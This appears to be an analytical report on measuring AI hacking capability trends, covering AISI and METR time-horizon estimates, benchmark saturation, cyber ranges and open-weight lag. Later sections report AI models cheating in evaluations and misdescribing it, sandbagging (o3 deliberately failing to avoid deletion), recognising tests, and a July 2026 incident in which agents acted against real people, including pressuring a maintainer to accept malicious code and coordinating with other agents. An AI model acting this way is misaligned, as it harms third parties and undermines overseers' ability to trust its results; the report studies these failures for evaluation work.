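Human timings are another weak point. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its suite and relied on expert estimates for the rest. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that, in its own suite, about 80% of single timed attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's true length and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four.

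Noise in task times doesn't simply average out among the longest tasks. A task often ranks among the longest partly because someone overestimated it, so the longest tasks tend to be shorter than they look. This could make the doubling time look too short. For example, if the horizon seems to grow 16-fold in 32 months, it doubles four times, at eight months each. But if the long tasks really take only half their listed time and the short ones are right, the horizon grew eightfold, in three doublings of almost eleven months each. When METR tried to correct its own data for noisy timings, its 50% horizons for leading models fell by around 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

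AISI's suite has only six tasks that take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few human timings for any of them. Its estimates could therefore shift a lot if those six tasks happen to suit a model well or badly. A few long tasks had this effect on METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with all tasks included and 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks METR had made public. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning projects.

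AISI shows this uncertainty with a bootstrap. For each model, it drew 1,000 new sets of tasks and attempts at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and fitted the curve again to each set. The shaded bands cover the middle 95% of the results. Like the error bars on AISI's success rates, the bands reflect chance in the choice of tasks but not flaws that affect the whole suite, such as wrong timings.

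AISI also checked whether the 4.7 months depended on any single model by leaving out each model in turn and refitting the line. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which corresponds to growth of between 7.6 and 5.3 times a year. That range is narrow for a fit on so few models, though still wide for planning. AISI's estimate is less sensitive to any single model than the made-up example with horizons of 10, 20 and 80 minutes, where leaving out the last model raises the doubling time from four months to six and leaving out the first lowers it to three.

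*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted in late November, also found that METR's data give a fairly solid doubling time but much less certain individual time horizons. The analysis carried the uncertainty in human times, including failed human attempts, through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong.

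### Estimates from outside AISI

AISI compared its cyber figure with METR's results for software. Using METR's data for models from OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) onwards, it calculated that task length at 80% success doubled every 4.2 months, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. Lyptus Research applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks, with ten professional security experts, and found that task length at 50% success had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

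METR's own estimates vary with the period in the same way. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the doubling times. It found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The table converts these results to months and yearly growth.

| Estimate | Skill | Models since | Success level | Doubling time | Growth per year |
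|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Hacking | 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Hacking | 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 2019 | 50% | 6.5 months | 3.6 times |
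| METR, January 2026 | Software | 2023 | 50% | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 2024 | 50% | 2.9 months | 17 times |
| METR's data, fitted by AISI | Software | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

All three groups found faster growth in the later period, which is the most reliable result in the table. They agree less closely on the exact rate than the doubling times of 4.7, 4.2 and 5.7 months suggest. METR's data alone give doubling times from 2.9 to 6.5 months, depending on the start date of the trend line.

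The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. For models released since 2023, METR's old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days, and its new, larger suite gave 131. The new suite lowered the task-length estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, by 55% and 11%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models make the trend steeper. METR considers the new suite better, but thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

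Peters's amateur study, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks and found a doubling time of about five months over roughly five years of models. Lyptus later found a doubling time of nearly ten months over a similar period. Horizon estimates also vary widely between task suites. In July 2025 Peters put the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes, while AISI's figure for mid-2025 was over an hour.

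*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's latest results for public models on work relevant to AI research. Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". In May, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview, METR had already warned that measurements above 16 hours on its older suite were unreliable. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

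### Criticisms and METR's replies

METR's critics object to the curve, the scale and the tasks. METR has conceded the most on the curve, which is the most technical of the three disputes. The logistic curve assumes that a capable model almost never fails a very easy task, but models sometimes do. A few such failures flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR showed this effect by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were better.

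METR found that other reasonable curves would cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. In March 2026, it also corrected a penalty term that had mistakenly made the fitted curves too flat, which lowered some recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR argues that reasonable alternatives mostly stay within its published confidence intervals, which are very wide, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a critique posted in December 2025, wrote that many other curves still produce an exponential trend.

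The replies support the doubling time better than they support any one model's horizon. They also give AISI less support than METR, because AISI's May 2026 analysis rests on the 80% horizon, which is more sensitive to the curve. METR (2026) explained in a January note that the curve has only two adjustable numbers and so cannot fit the top and bottom of the success range separately. As a result, a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at long tasks that it usually fails. METR wrote that it had added the 80% figure as a check and an afterthought, and had kept the simple curve partly so that people could understand it.

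Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether equal steps on METR's chart are equal gains in ability. The two Berkeley statisticians reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time humans need to complete it, rather than assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose roughly in line with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

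This matters for AISI's early results because the cyber horizon it measured crossed much of that range between 2023 and 2025. Nobody has shown that hacking tasks have the same flat stretch. If they do, some of the early doublings required little gain in ability, and the fast growth since late 2024 is more impressive because it came where doublings were harder to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each system's general ability on the tasks without converting it to human time, and rescaled the result, they got a chart almost identical to METR's.

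*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) goes further and argues that AI ability has no scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature, and that claims of exponential improvement or of AI hitting a wall therefore have no firm basis. This is a good reason not to read a doubled time horizon as a doubling of capability. But human working time does have equal units, so the argument doesn't undermine the narrower finding that models now pass test tasks that take humans several times longer than those models passed a year ago.

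The most important objection for policy is that the tasks are tidier than real work. METR's tasks, like AISI's, come with clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (January 2026) criticised the benchmark as unrealistic when people were posting the chart as evidence that AI would soon replace much office work. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier, and that models do worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it. It says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs.

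The two sides disagree about whether the trend holds on messier work. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found lower success on the messier ones but a similar rate of improvement. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with time horizons of very different lengths. The critic replied in Transformer that those other tests share METR's faults. Many use guessed human times and similarly artificial tasks, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of them, so the critic considers their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. The reply somewhat weakens any claim that these tests independently confirm the trend. AISI's private tasks are harder for companies to train on than public ones, but they are no less open to the other two faults.

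### Trends, forecasts and changes of trend

Extending a fitted line into the future assumes that the same growth will continue, and past data give little help in testing that. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four different growth curves to METR's results. They match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR prefers the exponential because a straight-line trend and a hyperbolic one, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date, fitted its 2019 to 2025 data much worse. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown, and because tiny differences in the data would put the ceiling almost anywhere. These are sound reasons for fitting an exponential to past results, but they don't indicate when growth might slow.

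Projections from AISI's figures depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025. If that horizon doubled every eight months, it would reach about two hours after two years. If it doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach about nine hours. AISI writes that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

Forecasts based on METR's trend have been both too high and too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, a little above what the long-run trend implied. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, up from about five for Claude Opus 4.5, the longest horizon measured when Cotra made the forecast. Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too low. The 95%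 interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but Mythos Preview soon confirmed Cotra's general conclusion.

Extrapolated METR horizons may instead be too long for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is consistent with METR's results, since METR expects horizons to differ greatly between kinds of work. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October 2026. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence, but if the slower growth continued, it would undercut METR's finding that AI improves at about the same speed on messy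 and tidy tasks.

One model above the trend line is not enough to show that the trend has changed. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so with AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a model exactly on trend could appear almost five months early or late. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than these intervals suggest because the models share some of the same errors, but a small jump is still weak evidence of a change in trend.

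An early outlier can be the first sign of a real change. In 2025 o3 lay above METR's long-run line, with a probability of 0.006 that chance alone would put it there. Kwa and colleagues thought this might mean faster growth in 2024 and early 2025, and later models bore this out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are stronger evidence than o3 was, because they came from two different companies within a short time and exceeded AISI's line by a wide margin.

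To confirm a new trend, AISI would need to test several more models with the same token cap and scaffold, on tasks long enough to measure them, and find that a trend line with a bend predicts their results better than a straight one. Fixing the date of the bend in advance would also help, because choosing the starting point freely can make growth look faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for such a bend in several measures of AI progress. It found faster growth in three, which lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models directly on the results. On another measure, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. A faster trend in AISI's cyber suite would be good evidence about hacking, but hacking tasks with a flag are just as easy to check,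 so it would not show that models were improving faster at work that can't be marked automatically.

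## When models outgrow the tests or the results mislead

AISI's narrow cyber suite became saturated in the spring of 2026, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart. Mythos Preview passed all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and it passed the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

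### Why a perfect score gives no time horizon

A time horizon depends on the task length at which a model starts to fail often, so fitting the curve requires some failures. When a model passes every attempt at the longest tasks, a horizon of 50 hours fits the results about as well as one of 500, and the error bars have no useful upper limit. The lower limit is more reliable. If AISI made five attempts at each of the six tasks, a model with a true success rate of 80% would have only about a 1 in 800 chance of passing all 30. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is therefore very likely above eight hours, at least on tasks like these six.

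Small differences in success rate near 100% also correspond to large differences in horizon. Under METR's curve with β equal to 1, a model that passes 95% of its attempts at 12-hour tasks has an 80% horizon of 57 hours, and a model that passes 99% has one of 297 hours. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that gap equals about 11 months of progress. But 30 attempts cannot reliably distinguish the two models, because the weaker one would pass all 30 about one time in five.

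AISI keeps the token cap because it could not calculate horizons for the newest models without it. But the suite increasingly measures how much a model can do on a small token budget, which is narrower than its overall capability.

Other hacking tests have the same problem. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the OpenAI model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 85%. Scores on Irregular's evasion tasks were well below the maximum, at 52% and 51%, and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI announced that the model also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built from software vulnerabilities.

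Near-perfect scores on a public test may not reflect ability. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, suggests that if everyone scores 95%, companies may be training their models on the test. This is less likely with AISI's private tasks.

Harder tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark that used serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Each can cost between $50,000 and $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

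### From single tasks to whole networks

AISI has responded to saturation mainly by testing models on cyber ranges. Its first two ranges were The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. Both networks are small, nobody defends them, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI allows 40 times as many tokens on the ranges as on its short tasks, and thinks performance would probably still improve with more.

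Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint solved it in 6 of 10 and was the first model to solve Cooling Tower.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
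| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI takes the newer checkpoint's results as a sign that a model can become notably more capable without a new release. The results on The Last Ones alone are weak evidence for this, because two equally good checkpoints that together solved 9 of 20 runs would differ by three or more solves over a third of the time. Cooling Tower adds some support, since no model had solved it before.

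Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI planted a weak path in the earlier ranges for models to find, but according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy has no intentionally planted route. A model may fail on such a range because there is no way in, so only a success is unambiguous.

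GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy on every attempt, and GPT-6 Astra did so on all but one, which an infrastructure fault cut short. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model use. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI also reported that the Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before.

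AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that models can complete roughly doubles in the time AISI takes to build a range like this. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects to press coverage that compared the five months spent building the test with the five hours taken to pass it, since these are times for different tasks.

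### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released models. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the test can't show whether the models could stay hidden on a live network or how much harm they could do there. As Thesis9 notes, most companies have larger networks than Zero Energy, with cloud systems and real users that it lacks. A smaller network is easier to search but offers fewer ways in, so it is unclear whether its size made the test easier.

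A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started with an attacker's foothold. The result is therefore good evidence about moving through a hardened network, but much weaker evidence about breaking into one. The next version of the range will test starting inside and outside the network separately. The mistake also makes Zero Energy more like The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, where models start inside the network by design.

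Other limits may make the results too low. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, and it calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a four-day window would fit only two such runs one after another. Testers can run many attempts in parallel, but Axios reports that they often share one connection to the model and quickly hit its usage limits. A slow model may therefore score lower than it would with more time.

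### Continuing a series when the test changes

When AISI replaces a saturated test with a harder one, scores drop even if models keep improving. The drop can be large. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the technology company noze, reports that the model scored 100% on the original ExploitBench and 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. A chart that joined the two tests would show a 61-point fall with no change in the model. Part of the gap may come from harder problems, and part from the older vulnerabilities appearing in the model's training data.

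Testers can link an old test to a new one by running the same models on both. Suppose model A succeeds on 50% of attempts at the old test and 10% at the new one, and model B on 80% and 31%. A's odds are 1 to 1 on the old test and 1 to 9 on the new one, and B's are 4 to 1 and about 4 to 9. Both models' odds are nine times lower on the new test. If the same ratio holds for other models, one that scores 50% on the new test would have scored 90% on the old one, and one that scores 80% would have scored 97%. The 30-point gap between those two models on the new test would have been only 7 points on the old one, and easy to mistake for noise.

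Converting scores between an old test and a new one only works with models that score somewhere in the middle on both. GPT-6 Astra's 100% on the original ExploitBench could correspond to odds of success of 100 to 1 or 10,000 to 1, so its two scores can't be used to work out a conversion. Testers therefore need to introduce the new test before models' scores on the old one get close to 100%.

AISI's ranges lack such a link. Its May results for The Last Ones cover Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, while its Zero Energy results cover three later OpenAI models. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder but cannot say by how much. Rerunning more models might not help much. The Astra models would probably solve The Last Ones every time, and GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly failed Zero Energy, but neither a perfect score nor a string of failures can be used to convert results between the two ranges. Ranges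 of intermediate difficulty would be more useful, and AISI says it has built a series of harder ranges since April.

Rerunning old models has practical limits too. AISI can retest a closed model only while its developer keeps it available, and a model from 2023 would probably score zero on any current range. The best way to compare older models with newer ones is often to keep a set of easy tasks in the suite each time testers add harder ones.

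A pass-or-fail score on a long attack can also jump when the model's skill has improved only a little. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical model that has the same chance of completing each of 32 steps and stops at its first failure.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
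| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

As reliability per step rises from 90% to 98%, the model goes from almost never finishing the range to finishing it half the time. A headline about the first model to solve a range may therefore reflect steady progress. The average number of steps completed rises more smoothly, so it is a better basis for a trend than the solve rate. AISI plots this average for The Last Ones against the number of tokens used. Real steps are not equally hard, though, and several models may average 20 steps because the 21st is difficult.

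Zero Energy is harder to grade this way because AISI did not plan a route with a fixed list of steps. Time and cost can partly replace steps. Both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, but the median time fell from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168. These measures still separate models after the solve rate reaches 100%, although they also depend on the developer's prices and server speed.

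Running a model many times on one range does not replace a suite of different tests. Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would solve this network at least 78% of the time. They are weak evidence of how it would do on another network, which might lack the kind of weakness the model found in this one. AISI recognised the problem in May, when it left its ranges out of its time horizon estimates because it had only two.

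### Cheating pushes scores up

All these measures assume that a model that reaches the goal has done the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. In a hacking test, the model is supposed to break into only the target. Some models searched the internet for solutions, attacked other systems, or probed the test software to see whether it would leak the answer. The post's subtitle refers to "all of our capability evaluations", but its data come only from hacking tasks.

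All five models that AISI checked attempted to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, each rate would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance could explain most of the smaller differences between models but not the gap between the highest and lowest rates. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the language model it used to search the run records may have missed some attempts.

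An attempt to cheat inflates a score only if it works and nobody notices. AISI says that its staff read transcripts for all its published capability tests and that, to the best of its knowledge, the results it reports contain no undetected cheating. That is reassuring about obvious cheating, but it can't rule out cheating that a reviewer would fail to recognise.

How testers score the cheating they catch also affects the result. Suppose a model reaches the flag in 60 of 100 runs, 10 of them by cheating. Its score is 60% if testers count every flag, 50% if they count the cheating runs as failures, and 56% if they drop those runs. To measure a trend, they need to apply the same rule to every model. The choice of rule matters most for time horizons, which depend on a few long tasks. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

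Across the five models, AISI found no clear link between capability and the rate of attempted cheating, and it thinks the details of training matter more. Cheating at a constant rate would raise the level of a trend line more than its slope. The slope would be too steep if newer models cheated more successfully, and too shallow if testers had checked old results less carefully, leaving more false successes in the early scores. Searching old transcripts helps find these, and the US testing centre, CAISI, built a tool to look for cheating in its own past evaluations.

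Testers cannot rely on asking a model whether it cheated. The models AISI tested did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, and may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating either. Some never mentioned the cheating action there, and others considered whether it would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

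### Deliberate underperformance would push scores down

A model that recognises a test could also deliberately underperform, which testers call sandbagging. In the best-known example, described by O'Brien in *Evaluation Awareness*, OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test in 2025, along with a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. This shows that a model can sandbag when it finds a reason to, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests, which contain no such note.

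Models are getting better at recognising tests. In AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, whose results Anthropic published with the model, it correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed that it was aware of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. In April 2026, AISI reported that the open-source agent OpenClaw, running in an isolated test environment, had identified the institute by name despite initial countermeasures and inferred the identity of a human operator. Recognising a test makes it easier for a model to fail on purpose, though it does not mean the model will.

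Sandbagging, where a model hides its ability, would be hard to see in AISI's charts. The charts plot the best score so far, so a sandbagging model would leave the line flat, and readers would take this for slow AI progress. Scores for individual tasks would be more revealing. If a model failed easy tasks that its predecessor always passed, but solved harder ones, testers would have a reason to read its transcripts.

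The transcripts may not settle the question, because while cheating involves an action that a reviewer can find, a model that sandbags may just stop looking for an answer, as a less capable model would. O'Brien notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning, which is less useful if the model omits the relevant part. In December 2025, AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which it tested in an exercise where some models were hiding their abilities.

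Sandbagging is a much smaller worry for high scores than for low ones. GPT-6.2 Astra clearly did not hide the ability to solve Zero Energy. The low scores on the later steps of self-replication in the Trends Report are more open to doubt, because a model that hid its ability would look just like one that lacked it.

### The July 2026 incident and the pause in testing

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests run between 25 and 28 July 2026 to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. A continuous series of results needs this kind of overlap. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all, with open internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

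In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI investigated and found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being vigilant rather than on a technical barrier. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and AISI stopped all runs within an hour of the alert.

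Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. AISI recorded no such actions in the 44 runs by the other five models. These rates are a poor guide to how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

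The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Success rates and their error bars are calculated on the assumption that each attempt starts afresh. An attempt that builds on an earlier one breaks that assumption and could make a model look more capable than it is on its own.

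A mistake in the test instructions was part of the cause. In a number of runs, it led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going out of scope. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, since some agents did the same when they had everything they needed. AISI had also had a warning from an earlier test, which a configuration error had made impossible. The model in that test ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. AISI described the incident in its July post on cheating, published four days before these runs began. It later wrote that it had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

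Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. By late September there had been no comparable rise in real cyberattacks. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, responded to AISI's incident by calling for real-time oversight and warning against relying on detection after the fact.

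AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work that week. It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran, and changed how it designed its tests. Some safety work had continued during the pause. On 28 September, AISI published results from simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

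A pause of about two months need not leave a permanent gap in a trend line, because AISI plots models by release date. It can test a model late and still plot the result in the right place, as long as the developer keeps the same version available with its safeguards off. The same applies to models that AISI could not test before release for political reasons. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a report that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with AISI, and had withdrawn the request by October.

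The new security rules are harder to correct for. AISI says its standard practice before the incident was to give agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools. The Zero Energy tests in November ran with the internet off. Comparing cyber results from before and after the pause may therefore mix progress in the models with a change in the tools they could reach. Running a few models under both sets of rules would measure the difference, but it would give some of the most capable agents open internet access again. A safer check would be to rerun older models with the internet off and see how far their scores fall.

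## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, so AISI tracks how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. It treats that lag as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare.

### Calculating a lag

The lag is the time from a closed model's release to the release of the first open-weight model that scores at least as well on the same tests. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had about the same score on an Artificial Analysis index of AI tests, on 4 November, a lag of 64 days, or 2.1 months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this lag and several others from the index, whose scale stays the same over time.

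The measured lag depends on which dates are compared. Raschka counts from the day an open model's weights become public. Moonshot, for example, released the earlier Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish its weights by 27 July. For closed models, Raschka counts from public release but notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Counting from those earlier dates would make every lag longer.

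Closed models that no open model has matched yet are a bigger problem, because they have no measured lag to include in an average. The table shows a made-up case in December.

| Closed model | Released | First matched | Lag so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | April | 3 months |
| B | March | August | 5 months |
| C | June | Not yet | More than 6 months |
| D | September | Not yet | More than 3 months |

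The average lag for the two matched models is four months. If an open model matches C the following February and D in April, their lags will be eight and seven months, and the average for all four will be 5.75. The December average was too low because it left out the models that took longest to match.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and their methods also work here. Three months after release, an open model had matched one of the four closed models, which left 75% unmatched. Only B and C are known to have gone five months without a match. An open model matched one of these two, B, at five months, so the estimated unmatched share halves to 37.5%. The estimated median lag is therefore five months, the point by which more than half of the closed models should have a match.

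Raschka avoids the problem by working backwards from each open model to the first closed model that had reached its score, which always exists as long as closed models lead. But this gap is smallest on the day the open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had appeared. If a new open model took the lead every three months and was two months behind on arrival, the gap would range from two to five months and average three and a half.

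### The December 2025 estimate

In the Trends Report, AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months. Both ends of the range come from outside data, although AISI had also tested open models itself and included some in its self-replication chart. The four-month figure uses eight benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which cover mathematics, coding, reasoning and multilingual tasks. The eight-month figure uses METR's time horizons at 50% success.

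On its Artificial Analysis chart, AISI marked the closed models that no open model had matched by the third quarter of 2025, but it did not explain how they affected the four-month figure. If it averaged only the matched pairs, four months understates the lag. AISI called the eight-month figure an upper bound, probably because METR tests few open models and may have missed an earlier match.

AISI suggested two reasons for the difference. Developers of the leading open models may tune them more heavily for well-known benchmarks, which would shorten the lag on a public index without improving the models as much on other tasks. Alternatively, open models may struggle more than closed ones with long tasks. A private test of short tasks can help separate these explanations, because open models should be far behind on it if benchmark tuning is the cause and fairly close if task length is.

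The summary of the Trends Report says that the gap has narrowed over the past two years. The main text is more cautious, saying that the gap narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025 and that its size after that depended on which tests AISI used. Raschka's figures don't clearly show even the earlier narrowing, since Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) was 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) was 130 days behind. But two models on a different index are not enough to overturn AISI's account.

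### AISI's hacking study of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI published its first measurement of the lag from its own tests, which covered only hacking. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 70 of the 96 tasks in its narrow cyber suite. Each model had five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, so it trailed them by four months. The results were similar at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The open models matched the same closed models when AISI repeated the comparison on all 96 tasks and raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. This check mattered because newer models gain a lot from larger budgets, so the lower cap might have hidden a closed model's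 lead.

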